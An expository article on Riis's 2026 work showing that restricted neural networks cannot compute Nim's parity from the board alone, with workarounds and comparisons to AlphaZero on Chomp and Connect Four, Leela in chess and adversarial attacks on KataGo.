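A program that cannot compute the nim-sum from the board alone may be able to compute it another way. In the 2026 version of *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis proves that a restricted kind of neural network cannot play every Nim position correctly if its only input is the current position. He then gives three constructions that at least partly get around this limit: adding the previous position to the input, playing out several simulated games, and reading the heaps one at a time.

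Riis first posted the paper in November 2024, under the title "Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks". The 2026 version comes with proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proofs assume a few classical theorems about circuits.

### Friedman's challenge

In *AI Challenge*, Friedman (2017) asked a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics whether a program could discover for itself how to play Nim perfectly, well before Zhou and Riis tried it. He reasoned that because people already have a winning strategy, a computer has to play perfectly to avoid being "horribly slaughtered". The program could start with some general game theory, such as the idea of a game tree, but not with the strategy. If it was meant to discover the strategy as a mathematician would, Friedman thought it shouldn't learn from a huge collection of games in which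 one side plays perfectly, though he was curious what would happen if it did.

Joe Shipman replied the same day in the *AI Challenge* thread. He called Nim a superb test because correct play depends on "a global criterion that is very sensitive to any local variation". He wanted boards to have dozens or hundreds of heaps and the program to receive the heap sizes as tallies or in some other code, not simply in binary.

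John Schulman joined the discussion in October 2017. He reported his supervised tests of the nim-sum and, according to Riis, proposed feeding the heaps one at a time to a recurrent network. In February 2022, shortly before Zhou and Riis posted their first preprint, Friedman still guessed that the programs that had mastered chess and Go would probably not play Nim perfectly.

### AC0 and TC0

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A function is in the class *AC0* if, for every input length *n*, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it, with a depth that stays fixed as *n* grows and a size that grows no faster than some power of *n*. The AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.

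Parity is not in AC0. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites Johan Håstad's standard result that, at any fixed circuit depth, the number of gates needed to compute parity grows faster than any power of *n*.

In the simplest case, a circuit feeds a layer of AND gates into a single OR gate. To compute parity, it needs a separate AND gate for every string with an odd number of 1s. Each AND gate must check every bit, because flipping a bit it ignored would change the parity but not the gate's output. This takes eight AND gates for four bits and about 280 trillion for 49 bits, the number of counters on the study's seven-heap board.

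The class *TC0* also allows majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. With some constant inputs added, such a gate can test whether at least *k* of the original bits are 1, for any *k*. The number of 1s is odd exactly when, for some odd *k*, the test "at least *k*" succeeds and the test "at least *k* + 1" fails. For *n* bits, this takes about *n* majority gates and a few more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also describes parity as hard for AC0 and easy for TC0, where gates can count. A circuit can compute the parity of every column of the nim-sum in parallel, so TC0 circuits of fixed depth can play perfect Nim on boards of any size.

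It therefore matters whether AC0 or TC0 better describes a neural network. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) calls threshold circuits, the kind used in TC0, "a very natural model" for neural networks. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that transformers of fixed depth stay within AC0 if each number has a fixed number of bits, and within TC0 if the number of bits can grow with the input. With a fixed number of bits, they can't store a count once it gets too large.

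A standard 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, so its limited precision is not a practical concern on a board with 49 counters.

### Riis's restricted network

The network in Riis's theorem has a fixed number of layers, and its size grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each unit receives bits, some of which it may flip. It adds up the weights of the bits that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. All weights and thresholds come from one short list:

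0, 1/*D*, 2/*D*, ..., *W*/*D*

where *W* and *D* are the same for boards of every size. No weight is negative, and the threshold can never be more than *W* times the smallest nonzero weight.

These conditions limit how high a unit can count. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and the largest allowed threshold is 3. The unit can test whether at least three inputs are 1, but it would need a threshold of 50 to test whether at least half of them are.

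The same conditions put the whole network in AC0. If a unit's total reaches its threshold, some set of at most *W* active inputs is enough to reach it, because each one with a nonzero weight contributes at least 1/*D*. So we can replace the unit with one AND gate for each set of at most *W* inputs that would be enough, and an OR gate that combines their outputs. In the example, that takes 161,700 AND gates, one for every choice of three inputs out of 100. With *m* inputs, the number of AND gates grows no faster than *m* to the power *W*. Replacing every unit turns *L* layers of units into 2*L* layers of gates, not counting the NOT gates, and the size stays polynomial in the input length.

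### Why the current position is not enough

Zhou and Riis used one family of positions to separate champions from experts. Each position has one heap of two counters and *m* other heaps, each holding one counter or none. Riis writes it as (2, *b*₁, ..., *b*ₘ), where each *b* is 0 or 1.

The player to move can always win, but only by reducing the heap of two to one counter if the number of single counters is odd, or to zero if it is even. The correct new size of the heap is therefore the parity of *b*₁, ..., *b*ₘ.

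Suppose a restricted network could choose a winning move in every Nim position. Given any string of bits, we could substitute it for *b*₁, ..., *b*ₘ, run the network, and read the parity off its move. But the network is in AC0 and parity is not, so no such network exists.

The difficulty here is in choosing the move, not in evaluating the position. Every position in the family is winning, so a value network that always output "winning" would be correct on all of them without indicating which move to play. Evaluating positions is subject to the same limit once the heap of two is gone, because the player to move then wins exactly when the number of single counters is odd.

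The theorem applies to experts but not to all champions. For example, if the board consists of pairs of equal heaps, the second player can win by copying the opponent's moves, and Riis gives a fixed-depth circuit that does this for any number of pairs.

### Ordinary networks are outside the theorem

Ordinary networks have negative weights, and their thresholds can grow with the number of inputs. The theorem does not cover these features, both of which appear in the small ReLU network that computes four-bit parity. The theorem also does not cover normalization, which many networks use to rescale each output of a layer according to all the others. Riis says the theorem does not cover his own trained networks, which use signed floating-point weights, ReLU units and layer normalization.

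An earlier version of the paper described the fixed list of weights as a formalization of "32-bit precision". The latest version withdraws that interpretation and explains that a finite number format isn't enough to put a network in AC0, because the thresholds also have to stay small as the number of inputs grows.

The LSTM in the original study is outside the theorem for another reason. It updates its memory at every symbol, so it makes more updates on larger boards. The theorem covers only recurrent networks that make a fixed number of updates. It therefore can't explain why the program failed on seven heaps, but it gives researchers a way to ask which extra information or computation would make the problem easy for even a very weak network.

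### Adding the previous position

*Impartial Games* gave the network only the current position and called this "both sufficient and advantageous" because past moves don't affect who is winning in Nim. The current position is sufficient for a player who can compute the nim-sum, but past moves are useful to a player who can't.

Suppose a player leaves a position with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent changes one heap from *a* to *b*. The other heaps must have a nim-sum of *a*, because the nim-sum of all the heaps was zero before the move, so the new nim-sum is *a* ⊕ *b*. The player can compute it from the old and new sizes of that heap, however many heaps there are.

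Riis's example starts from heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero. The opponent cuts the heap of five to four, so the nim-sum of the new position is 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. To cancel it, the player tries each heap in turn:

- 3 ⊕ 1 = 2, which is smaller than 3
- 4 ⊕ 1 = 5, which is larger than 4
- 6 ⊕ 1 = 7, which is larger than 6

Only the first is a legal move, and it leaves heaps of 2, 4 and 6, whose nim-sum is again zero. If the opponent then takes the heap of 6, the change is 6 ⊕ 0 = 6. The player answers by cutting the heap of 4 to 4 ⊕ 6 = 2, which leaves two equal heaps.

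Riis's circuit does all of this at a depth of at most 20, for any number of heaps of any size. It compares the two frames heap by heap. Since only one heap has changed, an OR gate for each binary digit is enough to collect the difference. The circuit then tests all the heaps at once and picks the first legal reply.

This rule restores the nim-sum from before the opponent's move, so it can preserve a zero nim-sum but can't create one. All three of the study's starting boards have a nonzero nim-sum and no previous position, so the rule doesn't help with the opening move. A program could memorize that one move and use the rule from then on, which would make it a champion. It would still not be an expert, because it could be given a winning position reached by a move from another winning position, where the difference between the frames is not the nim-sum.

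The earlier position in the input has to be the one the player left after its own move, so that only the opponent's move separates it from the current one. If a program received only the positions in which it had to move, consecutive positions would be two moves apart. AlphaZero's input includes the required position because it contains the last eight positions, but the Nim program's input did not include it.

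### The two-frame experiment

Riis tested the idea on a board with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with each heap's size written as four bits. He generated a million examples. In each one, a perfect player started from a random winning position and made a winning move, which left a nim-sum of zero. An opponent then made a random move. The network had to find a winning reply, and the training label listed all the winning replies.

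One network received only the position after the random move, and another received the positions before and after it. Both had two hidden layers of 256 units, but the second network had about 12 percent more weights because its input was larger. Each trained for 200 passes through 80 percent of the examples. The board has about 10²⁴ possible positions, so neither network could do well on the 100,000 test examples by memorizing positions.

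| Epoch | Two-frame accuracy | Wrong moves in the test | Wrong only in the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 23 | 53.8% | 46,206 | 46,204 |
| 45 | 87.6% | 12,437 | 12,437 |
| 67 | 98.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 178 | 99.998% | 2 | 2 |

The one-frame network stayed between 7.5 and 8.1 percent throughout. *NIM*, a demonstration page that plots the two learning curves, describes this as near chance. The latest version of the paper omits the comparison because Riis did not measure how well random play would do. We estimate that a random legal move wins about 6.7 percent of the time, since a typical position on this board has about 150 legal moves and about ten of them win.

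By epoch 23, the two-frame network got almost everything right except the lowest binary digit of the change it made to a heap. Its accuracy on that digit stayed at about 54 percent for many epochs before it began to improve. An earlier version of the paper attributed this plateau to a shortcut in which the network always assumed that the lowest digit of the nim-sum was 1, which was true in 53.55 percent of the examples. In the latest version, Riis no longer treats the match between these percentages as evidence of that shortcut, and he does not explain why the network learned the lowest digit last.

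The experiment shows that two frames make the task learnable with correct labels, but only by making it much easier. In every example, the earlier position had a nim-sum of zero, so the answer was always the difference between two four-bit numbers in the input. The one-frame network had to combine all 20 heaps. Each binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of 20 of the 80 input bits, and gradient training is bad at finding such parities, so the one-frame network's failure would be unsurprising even without the AC0 theorem. The two-frame network's high score also doesn't measure how well it handles positions that follow a mistake by both players.

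An earlier version of the paper included matches between saved copies of the networks, starting from random positions. Riis dropped these matches from the latest version. When both sides played their highest-rated move, the two-frame networks won 596 of 1,000 games against the one-frame networks. With a search of 200 simulations per move, they won 159 of 200. The first result is modest for a network that answers almost perfectly in the test, partly because some of the saved copies came from early in training. The rule's own limit probably contributed too. About 15 in 16 random starting positions have a nonzero nim-sum, and the player can't use the rule to restore a zero nim-sum until they happen to leave one.

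### Playing out several simulated games

A *rollout* is a simulated game played to the end, with a fixed policy choosing the moves for both sides. Riis designed a set of policies whose rollouts reveal a position's nim-sum without needing an earlier frame.

Each binary digit has its own policy. The policy for the fours digit, for example, takes four counters at a time from any heap that has at least four, then one at a time when no such heap is left. The player who starts wins the rollout if the total number of moves is odd.

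The number of fours that fit into a heap is odd exactly when the heap's fours digit in binary is 1, so the total over all heaps is odd exactly when the fours digit of the nim-sum is 1. Likewise, the number of single counters taken afterwards is odd exactly when the units digit of the nim-sum is 1. The result of the rollout therefore gives the XOR of the fours and units digits, while the policy that always takes one counter gives the units digit alone.

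On the study's five-heap opening, [1,3,5,7,9], the four rollouts go as follows:

| Counters taken at a time | Large moves | Moves of one counter | Total | Starting player | Digit of the nim-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 25 | 25 | wins | units: 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 | wins | twos: 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 | wins | fours: 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 17 | 18 | loses | eights: 1 |

Because the units digit is 1, each of the other three rollouts gives a digit of 0 if the starting player wins and 1 if the starting player loses. The resulting nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9, which is correct.

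Each move in these rollouts only requires comparing heap sizes, which a restricted network can do. The parity comes from the alternation of turns over a long game. The rollouts take a long time, however, with 71 simulated moves for this position and 740 for a board with 20 heaps of 15.

One of these policies alone would not be enough. Riis proved that, on boards with many heaps of up to 15 counters, a restricted network given the board and the result of one such rollout can find a winning move in at most about two in 15 winning positions. The rollout gives the network only one binary fact about the nim-sum, so it has to guess the rest.

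To test the idea, Riis trained a network with four policy outputs, or heads, to imitate the four policies on 200,000 positions. He used it to classify 2,000 new positions with 20 heaps, half winning and half losing. A simple controller ran the rollouts one after another, starting with the units policy. It declared the position winning as soon as the starting player won a rollout, and losing if that never happened.

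The controller classified all 2,000 positions correctly, using an average of 2.87 rollouts. With the units policy alone, it classified 76.8 percent correctly. This is close to the expected accuracy, because the units digit is 1 for only eight of the 15 nonzero nim-sums, and positions with the other seven are misclassified as losing.

Despite the controller's perfect score, the heads for the fours and eights digits gave the same rollout result as the policies they were imitating in only 73.5 and 74.0 percent of positions. All their errors were on winning positions, because a single false win on a losing position would have made the controller wrong. On winning positions, the two heads were right only 469 and 480 times out of 1,000. The controller still answered correctly because it often stopped before reaching those heads, and because one win in any rollout was enough. A player would need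 all four digits to calculate the nim-sum and choose a move from it, and this network could not supply them reliably.

Long rollouts are also fragile. Riis illustrates this by giving each move a small independent chance of flipping the final result. With a 1 percent chance, the result is right 68 percent of the time after 50 moves, but only 52 percent after 150, about the length of a one-counter-at-a-time rollout on the 20-heap board. These figures are only a rough guide because a real mistake doesn't always flip the result, but they show why a head that is nearly right about each move may still get the final result wrong.

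### Reading the heaps one at a time

The remaining construction does the sum much as a person would. The program starts with zero and XORs each heap into the running total in turn. On [1,3,5,7,9], the running totals are 1, 2, 7, 0 and 9.

Each step is a small circuit of fixed depth, and the memory needs only as many bits as the largest heap. The number of steps grows with the number of heaps, which is why the AC0 theorem doesn't apply. Unlike the two-frame rule, the running total works from any position, so it also finds the first winning move.

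However, the nim-sum alone is not enough to identify which heap to change, and by the end of the scan the program no longer has the heap sizes. Riis gives two solutions. The program can read the board again and stop at the first heap that would get smaller when XORed with the nim-sum, which is the heap of nine in the example. Or it can store the whole board during the first reading, which takes much more memory. With *N* heaps, reading the board twice takes 2*N* + 2 updates per move.

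Riis credits the basic idea to Schulman and did not train a recurrent network himself. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) provide some encouraging evidence in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained recurrent networks to compute the parity of bit strings. One network, with a single layer of 100 units, trained on every string of up to ten bits. Networks trained on such short strings sometimes gave correct answers at every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

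Van Rossem and Saxe found that the network at first kept a separate internal state for each string, much like a lookup table. Once it fitted the training data, states began to merge if they required the same answers whatever bits came next. When enough had merged, a finite set of states could handle strings of any length, and the error on long strings dropped suddenly. Their theory predicts that merging requires enough training data and small starting weights.

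The running nim-sum of heaps with up to 15 counters consists of four parities, one for each binary digit, so tracking it takes 16 states instead of the two needed for simple parity. Learning this seems feasible with the same kind of training, though nobody has shown it for a program that also has to choose moves.

The original study gives reason not to expect too much from recurrence alone, since its LSTM already read the board step by step. But that LSTM read tallies, which require up to 224 memory states on the seven-heap board, and had to choose a move after a single reading. Most importantly, it learned from the results of its own games, while van Rossem and Saxe's networks were given the correct answer for every string.

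### What remains for self-play

Riis acknowledges that he has not shown that self-play can find any of these solutions. His networks learned from correct moves or from policies he designed. An earlier version of the paper describes a training scheme closer to AlphaZero's, in which the learner uses tree search against a nearly perfect teacher, but it gives no results. Riis says only that learning strong play from wins and losses can be difficult even with such a teacher.

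Each experiment was run only once, with one random seed. Riis has not released a public package of code and data for reproducing the results. He lists repeated runs, networks with equal numbers of weights, and tests on other kinds of positions as future work.

The experiments also relax the terms of the 2017 challenge. They use labels from perfect play, which Friedman wanted to keep from the learner, and give heap sizes in binary, which Shipman wanted to avoid. Riis acknowledges that the program in the original study had neither form of help.

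Self-play would make the two-frame rule harder to discover than it was in his experiment. Random play on the 20-heap board leaves a nim-sum of zero only about once in 16 moves, so in the great majority of early training positions the difference between the two frames would give the wrong reply. The useful pattern would become common only after the program had started to play well.

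## Other impartial games, chess and Go

Zhou and Riis trained programs only on Nim, but in *Impartial Games* they infer that the difficulties they found "naturally extend to the broader class of impartial games". Their reason is that every impartial game can be translated into Nim.

The translation comes from the Sprague-Grundy theorem, by which every position of an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. But equivalent positions can differ in how hard they are to learn to play. The theorem also applies to Nim with several heaps, and the study's seven-heap opening has a nim-sum of 15, so it is equivalent to one heap of 15 counters. A program could learn almost at once to win from a single heap by taking all of it, but seven-heap Nim is harder to learn.

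The Sprague–Grundy theorem guarantees that each position has an equivalent Nim heap, but the size of that heap may be hard to find. In seven-heap Nim, finding it is the only hard part.

### An easy impartial game and a hard one

Parity matters in Nim because the player has to combine the sizes of many independent heaps. An impartial game that doesn't split into many parts may not involve a large parity problem.

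Chomp on a square board is an easy example. The players take turns choosing a square on a grid, and each choice removes all remaining squares in the rectangle from that square to the bottom right corner. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves only the top row and the left column. These two arms have the same length, and each works like a Nim heap, because taking a square also removes the rest of the arm beyond it. The first player then wins by copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. On a 10×10 board, about 185,000 positions are possible before the opening move and about 100 after it.

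An AlphaZero-style program can learn this. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained such programs on Chomp and Connect Four and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In sample Chomp games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program took the diagonal square and then gave the copying reply on every turn. The losing side removed only one square at a time in both games, so they don't show whether the program would copy larger moves.

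In Geography, an impartial game, the players take turns moving a single token along arrows between points. The token may never return to a point it has already visited, and a player who cannot move loses. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve all such problems. Every Geography position still has a Grundy value, but nobody knows a quick way to find it. Because there is only one token, the game has no separate parts to add up, so a neural network that could compute parity perfectly would still have to do the hard part, which is working out who wins.

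Zhou and Riis themselves list Geography and Node Kayles as PSPACE-complete impartial games, which makes their general claim harder to understand. Riis cautions, however, that a game can be hard in the worst case and still be easy on the positions a particular test uses.

Parity can decide the winner without affecting the choice of move. With a hundred heaps of one counter each, all moves are equally good, so a policy network that has learned nothing plays perfectly.

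### Finding Nim inside another game

Looking for Nim inside other games is a better way to extend the result. Zhou and Riis do this for Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game invented by John Conway and Michael Paterson. The game starts with a few spots. On each turn, a player draws a curve between two spots, or from a spot back to itself, without crossing any other line, and adds a new spot on the curve. No spot may have more than three lines, and the last player able to move wins.

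The construction uses a small Sprouts position whose spots cannot be joined to anything outside it. Its Grundy value is 3, so a drawing with *n* separate copies behaves like Nim with *n* heaps of three counters. To play perfectly from there, a program has to combine the copies' values into a nim-sum, and each of its two binary digits is the parity of *n* bits.

This shows that a Sprouts expert must be able to solve large parity problems, but not that a champion must. A normal game starts from bare spots, and Zhou and Riis don't examine how often such a game produces many of these closed-off regions. Winning moves are also relatively common in Nim with heaps of three. If all heap sizes from zero to three are equally likely, about one legal move in three wins in a typical winning position, however many heaps there are. On the study's seven-heap board, the figure was 7 percent.

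Riis has since withdrawn the general claim. In the 2026 version of his paper on circuits, he writes that not every impartial game contains "a hard parity aggregation task". His impossibility theorem covers Nim, and he says that extending it to another game requires explicitly encoding the parity problem in that game. He also notes that a program that had learned Nim would have only some of what it needs for other impartial games, because the values of a game's separate parts can be hard to compute.

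Riis proposes Sprouts, Chomp and Grundy's game as future tests for self-play, because mathematicians only partly understand their structure. For Sprouts, there is a conjecture about who wins from each number of starting spots, but no proof. A program that only predicted the winner from the number of spots would have learned little, so Riis suggests testing whether it finds winning moves in the middle of the game. For Grundy's game, he suggests testing programs on heap sizes that they didn't train on, to see whether they learned a pattern or memorized a table.

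### Chomp on rectangular boards

Chomp is much harder when the board isn't square. The first player can still win on every rectangle larger than a single square, which can be proved by an argument called strategy stealing. If opening with the bottom right square alone were a losing move, the opponent would have a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with that reply and reached the same position, because every opening move removes the bottom right square. The argument proves that a winning opening exists but doesn't identify it.

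On a 9×10 board, two of the 90 opening moves win. On a 10×11 board, only one of the 110 does. Kong and colleagues tested three versions of the learner on these boards:

- plain AlphaZero, which sees only the current position;
- a version that sees the three most recent positions, based on Riis's two-frame idea;
- a version that sees only the current position but also learns from the solver's moves.

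The Chomp experiments used a network of nine residual blocks with 128 channels and 800 simulations per move. Each program trained on 7,000 self-play games, and the training was repeated with three random seeds. If the training games were about as long as the later test games, plain AlphaZero trained on about 1.6 positions for every possible position on the 9×10 board and 0.5 on the 10×11 board. The corresponding estimate for seven-heap Nim was 1.2.

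The third version adds one term to the training loss. For each position from self-play, the solver lists the winning moves, and the extra term rewards the policy network for giving them high probabilities. On the 10×11 opening, the training target puts about 90 percent of the probability on the one winning move and spreads the rest over the other 109 moves. The self-play games, the search and the value network's targets are otherwise unchanged.

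Kong and colleagues then recorded 60 complete self-play games for each version and board. They checked every Chomp move from a winning position against the solver, since no move from a losing position can be correct. They also tested a few dozen positions reached by random play.

| | Plain | Three frames | Solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chomp 9×10:** games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
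| Correct moves in these games | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Correct moves in random positions | 17 of 34 | 6 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| **Chomp 10×11:** games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Correct moves in these games | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Correct moves in random positions | 14 of 35 | 10 of 35 | 29 of 35 |
| **Connect Four:** games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | not tested | 0 of 60 |
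| Correct moves in these games | 78.5% | not tested | 84.9% |
| Correct moves in random positions | 33 of 56 | not tested | 43 of 56 |

On both rectangular Chomp boards, plain AlphaZero opened with a losing move in all 60 games. It played consistently well only towards the end, when few squares were left. Kong and colleagues call its play strong, but they report no matches against other opponents in either game, so there is little evidence for that claim.

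The program found the winning opening on the 10×10 board but not on the 9×10 board, which has about half as many possible positions, so board size alone doesn't explain the failure. On the square board, one move leads into a tiny set of positions with a simple rule. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rectangles of this size.

### Why earlier positions didn't help in Chomp

The three-frame version did no better than plain AlphaZero, and on the 9×10 board it did clearly worse. This doesn't contradict Riis's result for Nim, where the two-frame rule relies on the board being made of separate heaps. A Chomp move cuts a piece out of a connected shape, and there is no known rule for finding the reply by comparing the shapes before and after the move.

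Even in Nim, earlier positions don't help with the opening move, and the three-frame program made its first mistake on that move in all 60 games on each board.

### What the solver's moves changed

The version trained with the solver's moves chose a winning move 793 times out of 793 in its 60 games on the 10×11 board. It had the same kind of network and the same number of training games as the plain version. So this kind of network can represent good play on that board, and 7,000 games are enough to learn it when the program is given correct moves.

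But it chose a losing move in six of the 35 random positions on that board. In the Nim study's terms, it seems to be a champion but not an expert. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play in full games keeps the program away from the positions where it is weak.

The 9×10 results suggest the opposite. The program got all 34 random positions right but made at least one mistake in 26 of its 60 full games, with the first mistake coming after about 12 moves on average. The random test is too small to show that it was an expert, because a player who went wrong in one position out of twenty would still get 34 in a row right about one time in six. With only three training runs per board, it is also hard to tell whether the larger board was easier or the runs on it were lucky.

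Wrong labels are a likely reason the plain version failed. Kong and colleagues found that players won from 3.1 percent of losing positions on the 9×10 board and 4.3 percent on the 10×11 board. They did not count losses from winning positions. In their sample 9×10 game, the second player won after both sides had made mistakes. If the program had trained on that game, 8 of the 23 labels would have been wrong, with three losing positions labelled as wins and five winning positions labelled as losses.

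Perfect labels helped much less in Riis's experiment with 20 heaps of Nim than in the Chomp study. A network that saw only the current Nim position stayed at about 8 percent accuracy. We would expect this difference if large parity problems add a difficulty of their own. But the comparison is loose, because the 20-heap board has about 10²⁴ positions while the 10×11 Chomp board has about 350,000, and the two studies used different kinds of network.

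### Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players drop discs of their own colour into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. The game is partisan because each player has their own discs, so its positions have no Grundy values and its strategy involves no nim-sum.

After 14,000 training games, plain AlphaZero agreed with the solver on 78.5 percent of its moves, and it usually first disagreed on the first or second move. Training with the solver's moves raised agreement to 84.9 percent and delayed the first disagreement to about the sixth move, but both versions disagreed with the solver at least once in every game.

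The test is stricter than the one for Chomp because the solver chooses the fastest win and the slowest loss, so a move that keeps a win but takes longer counts as wrong. In the sample game by plain AlphaZero, 8 of the 39 moves differed from the solver's choices. Three of them changed only the length of the game, and the other five changed the result. The first of these five was the opening disc, played in the second column from the right, which turned a win into a loss. Of the four later errors, two turned a win into a draw and two turned a draw into a loss.

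These mistakes in Connect Four show that an AlphaZero-style learner can fall short of perfect play even in a game with no nim-sum to compute. A missed winning move in Nim is therefore not enough to show that parity was the cause. The parity explanation could still be right, since two games can be hard for different reasons.

Connect Four also involves parity. Late in the game, players often have to fill the remaining columns one disc at a time, and whether a winning square is in an odd or even row can determine who gets to play there. A square's row is fixed and visible on the board, so its parity is much easier to read than the parity of dozens of counters. Weighing several winning squares against one another can still be difficult.

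Kong and colleagues blame the weak learning signal from self-play, in which the network has to imitate a search that depends on the network's own errors. They acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate this cause and that doing so would take runs with different amounts of search and different networks. They also didn't start self-play games from late positions, which could show whether the programs get too little practice there. They warn against applying their results to games other than these two.

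Across their experiments and the Nim study, plain AlphaZero handled square Chomp and partisan Nim well but played rectangular Chomp and Connect Four badly by the solver's standard. Each pair contains one impartial game and one partisan game, so whether a game is impartial is a poor guide to whether these programs can learn it. It can even be hard to tell whether a game is impartial. *Impartial Games* mentions Dawson's chess, a pawn game that looks partisan but is impartial.

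### A chess position that imitates Nim

Zhou and Riis also looked for parity problems in chess. They used Leela Chess Zero with a network of 30 residual blocks and 384 filters, larger than AlphaZero's. They compared the two programs on an ordinary position for which AlphaZero's evaluations have been published. Both programs chose the same move, and after four million simulations they gave White almost the same chance of winning (73.1 and 73.5 percent).

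Zhou and Riis then built a pawn ending in which whoever has to move on the right side of the board loses, so each player tries to make the last spare pawn move on the left. They compare the left side to Nim with heaps of three and two, where a player may remove only one or two counters at a time.

White wins by moving the c-pawn one square. Leela's policy network preferred to move the a-pawn two squares, which loses.

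| White's move | Prior | Value network's estimate of White's winning chances | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2-a4 | 50.4% | 18.4% | loss |
| c3-c4 | 20.7% | 90.3% | win |
| a2-a3 | 15.4% | 9.2% | loss |

The value network evaluated all three moves correctly. The policy network ranked c3-c4 second, and after three nodes (positions examined by the search) Leela already rated it as the best move. In the Nim position [1,3,5,5,9], by contrast, the winning move had a tiny prior and the search hardly ever tried it.

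The comparison with Nim also fails for a2-a4, the move Leela preferred, because the equivalent move in the heap game would have been correct. The move c3-c4 corresponds to taking one counter from the heap of three, which wins by leaving two equal heaps. The move a2-a4 corresponds to taking both counters from the heap of two, which also wins because it leaves a single heap of three, a losing position under this rule.

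The move a2-a4 loses in chess because a pawn can advance two squares only on its first move. White's c-pawn has already moved, so White cannot take two counters from the remaining heap when necessary. A player who knew the theory of the heap game perfectly but ignored this detail would see nothing wrong with a2-a4. The example therefore shows that the policy network miscounted spare moves, but it is weak evidence that the network had trouble with parity.

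Zhou and Riis write that Leela generally struggles with *zugzwang*, where a player would be better off not having to move. These positions are the part of chess most like Nim, because the result depends on whose turn it is when the spare moves run out. But one constructed position can't show how common the weakness is. A set of endings with increasing numbers of independent pawn groups would be a better test, since the parity problem would grow while the rest of the position stayed similar.

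The network is also old. Zhou and Riis used one from Leela's T60 series and quoted engine ratings from August 2021. Leela's developers have since moved to transformer networks, and *Impartial Games* gives no results for them, so the 50.4 percent preference for the losing move applies only to the 2021 network. Anyone could repeat the test on a current network, because Leela's networks are public.

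### The mate that Leela missed

The study's other main chess example comes from a game between Leela and the traditional engine Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a move to c2. Leela's policy network gave this move a prior of 16.5 percent and gave a higher prior, 35.9 percent, to a check on a5. After searching more than a million nodes, Leela hadn't found the mate. Zhou and Riis say a traditional alpha-beta search would usually find such a mate almost instantly.

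The mate depends on a particular sequence of moves, which the program failed to follow to its end. They don't connect this failure with parity, and they don't identify any count of spare moves or any set of independent parts in the position.

The prior alone doesn't explain the failure either. The policy network ranked the winning first move second, at 16.5 percent, and the value network rated it at 63.5 percent, against 64.5 percent for the check. A million-node search could easily have examined it. The search probably went wrong further along the line, where it may have neglected one of White's later moves. Averaging can also hide a forced win, because a move's value includes all the inferior continuations that the search has tried after it.

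The study also includes a simpler example of the same kind of problem. White could checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen, but the policy network gave the sacrifice a probability of only 16 percent and a knight move 61 percent. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 nodes and found the mate after 15. The policy network underrated an unusual winning move in both positions, but the longer mate required several precise moves in a row, and there the search didn't make up for the network's bad guidance.

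The missed mate is still relevant to the Nim study as evidence that a tree search guided by a strong network can overlook a winning line for a very long time. It supports only this general point about search, not the explanation based on parity.

### Weaknesses of Go programs

*Impartial Games* also draws a parallel with KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. The paper cites Lan and colleagues (2022), who made small changes to Go positions that kept the best move the same but led KataGo to play a worse one. They concluded that the program lacked general knowledge it could apply to every legal position.

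Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength, mostly by getting KataGo to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. The attacking program was not good at Go in general. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) reports that people found positions that would lose to relative beginners but easily defeat a Go program.

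*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences against this weakness: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeatedly training against new attackers, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them.

Like the five-heap and six-heap Nim programs, the Go programs learned from games that began at the standard starting position, and they became reliable in the positions that good play reaches from there. Both groups made mistakes when someone led them into other positions. Queen Mary University of London likewise describes the broader lesson of the Nim study as a warning about systems that do well in common cases but remain "brittle in rare-but-important ones".

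The seven-heap program failed on its own starting position, which began every training game, so unfamiliarity can't explain the failure. KataGo, by contrast, plays the opening of a normal game superbly.

The mistakes also differ in kind. In Go, a player has to follow the connections around a ring of stones to judge whether the opponent can capture it, while adding a single counter anywhere on a Nim board changes the nim-sum. Go has no equivalent of the nim-sum, so researchers can't list all of KataGo's errors and have to search for them, usually by training an attacker. That also makes it hard to know when a repair is complete.

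## Learners that can write out intermediate steps

A person who knows how to win at Nim usually needs pencil and paper to write the heap sizes in binary and work out the nim-sum before choosing a move. The Nim program could not write out intermediate steps. Its network had to go from the board to a move in a single pass, and its search could only try out more moves.

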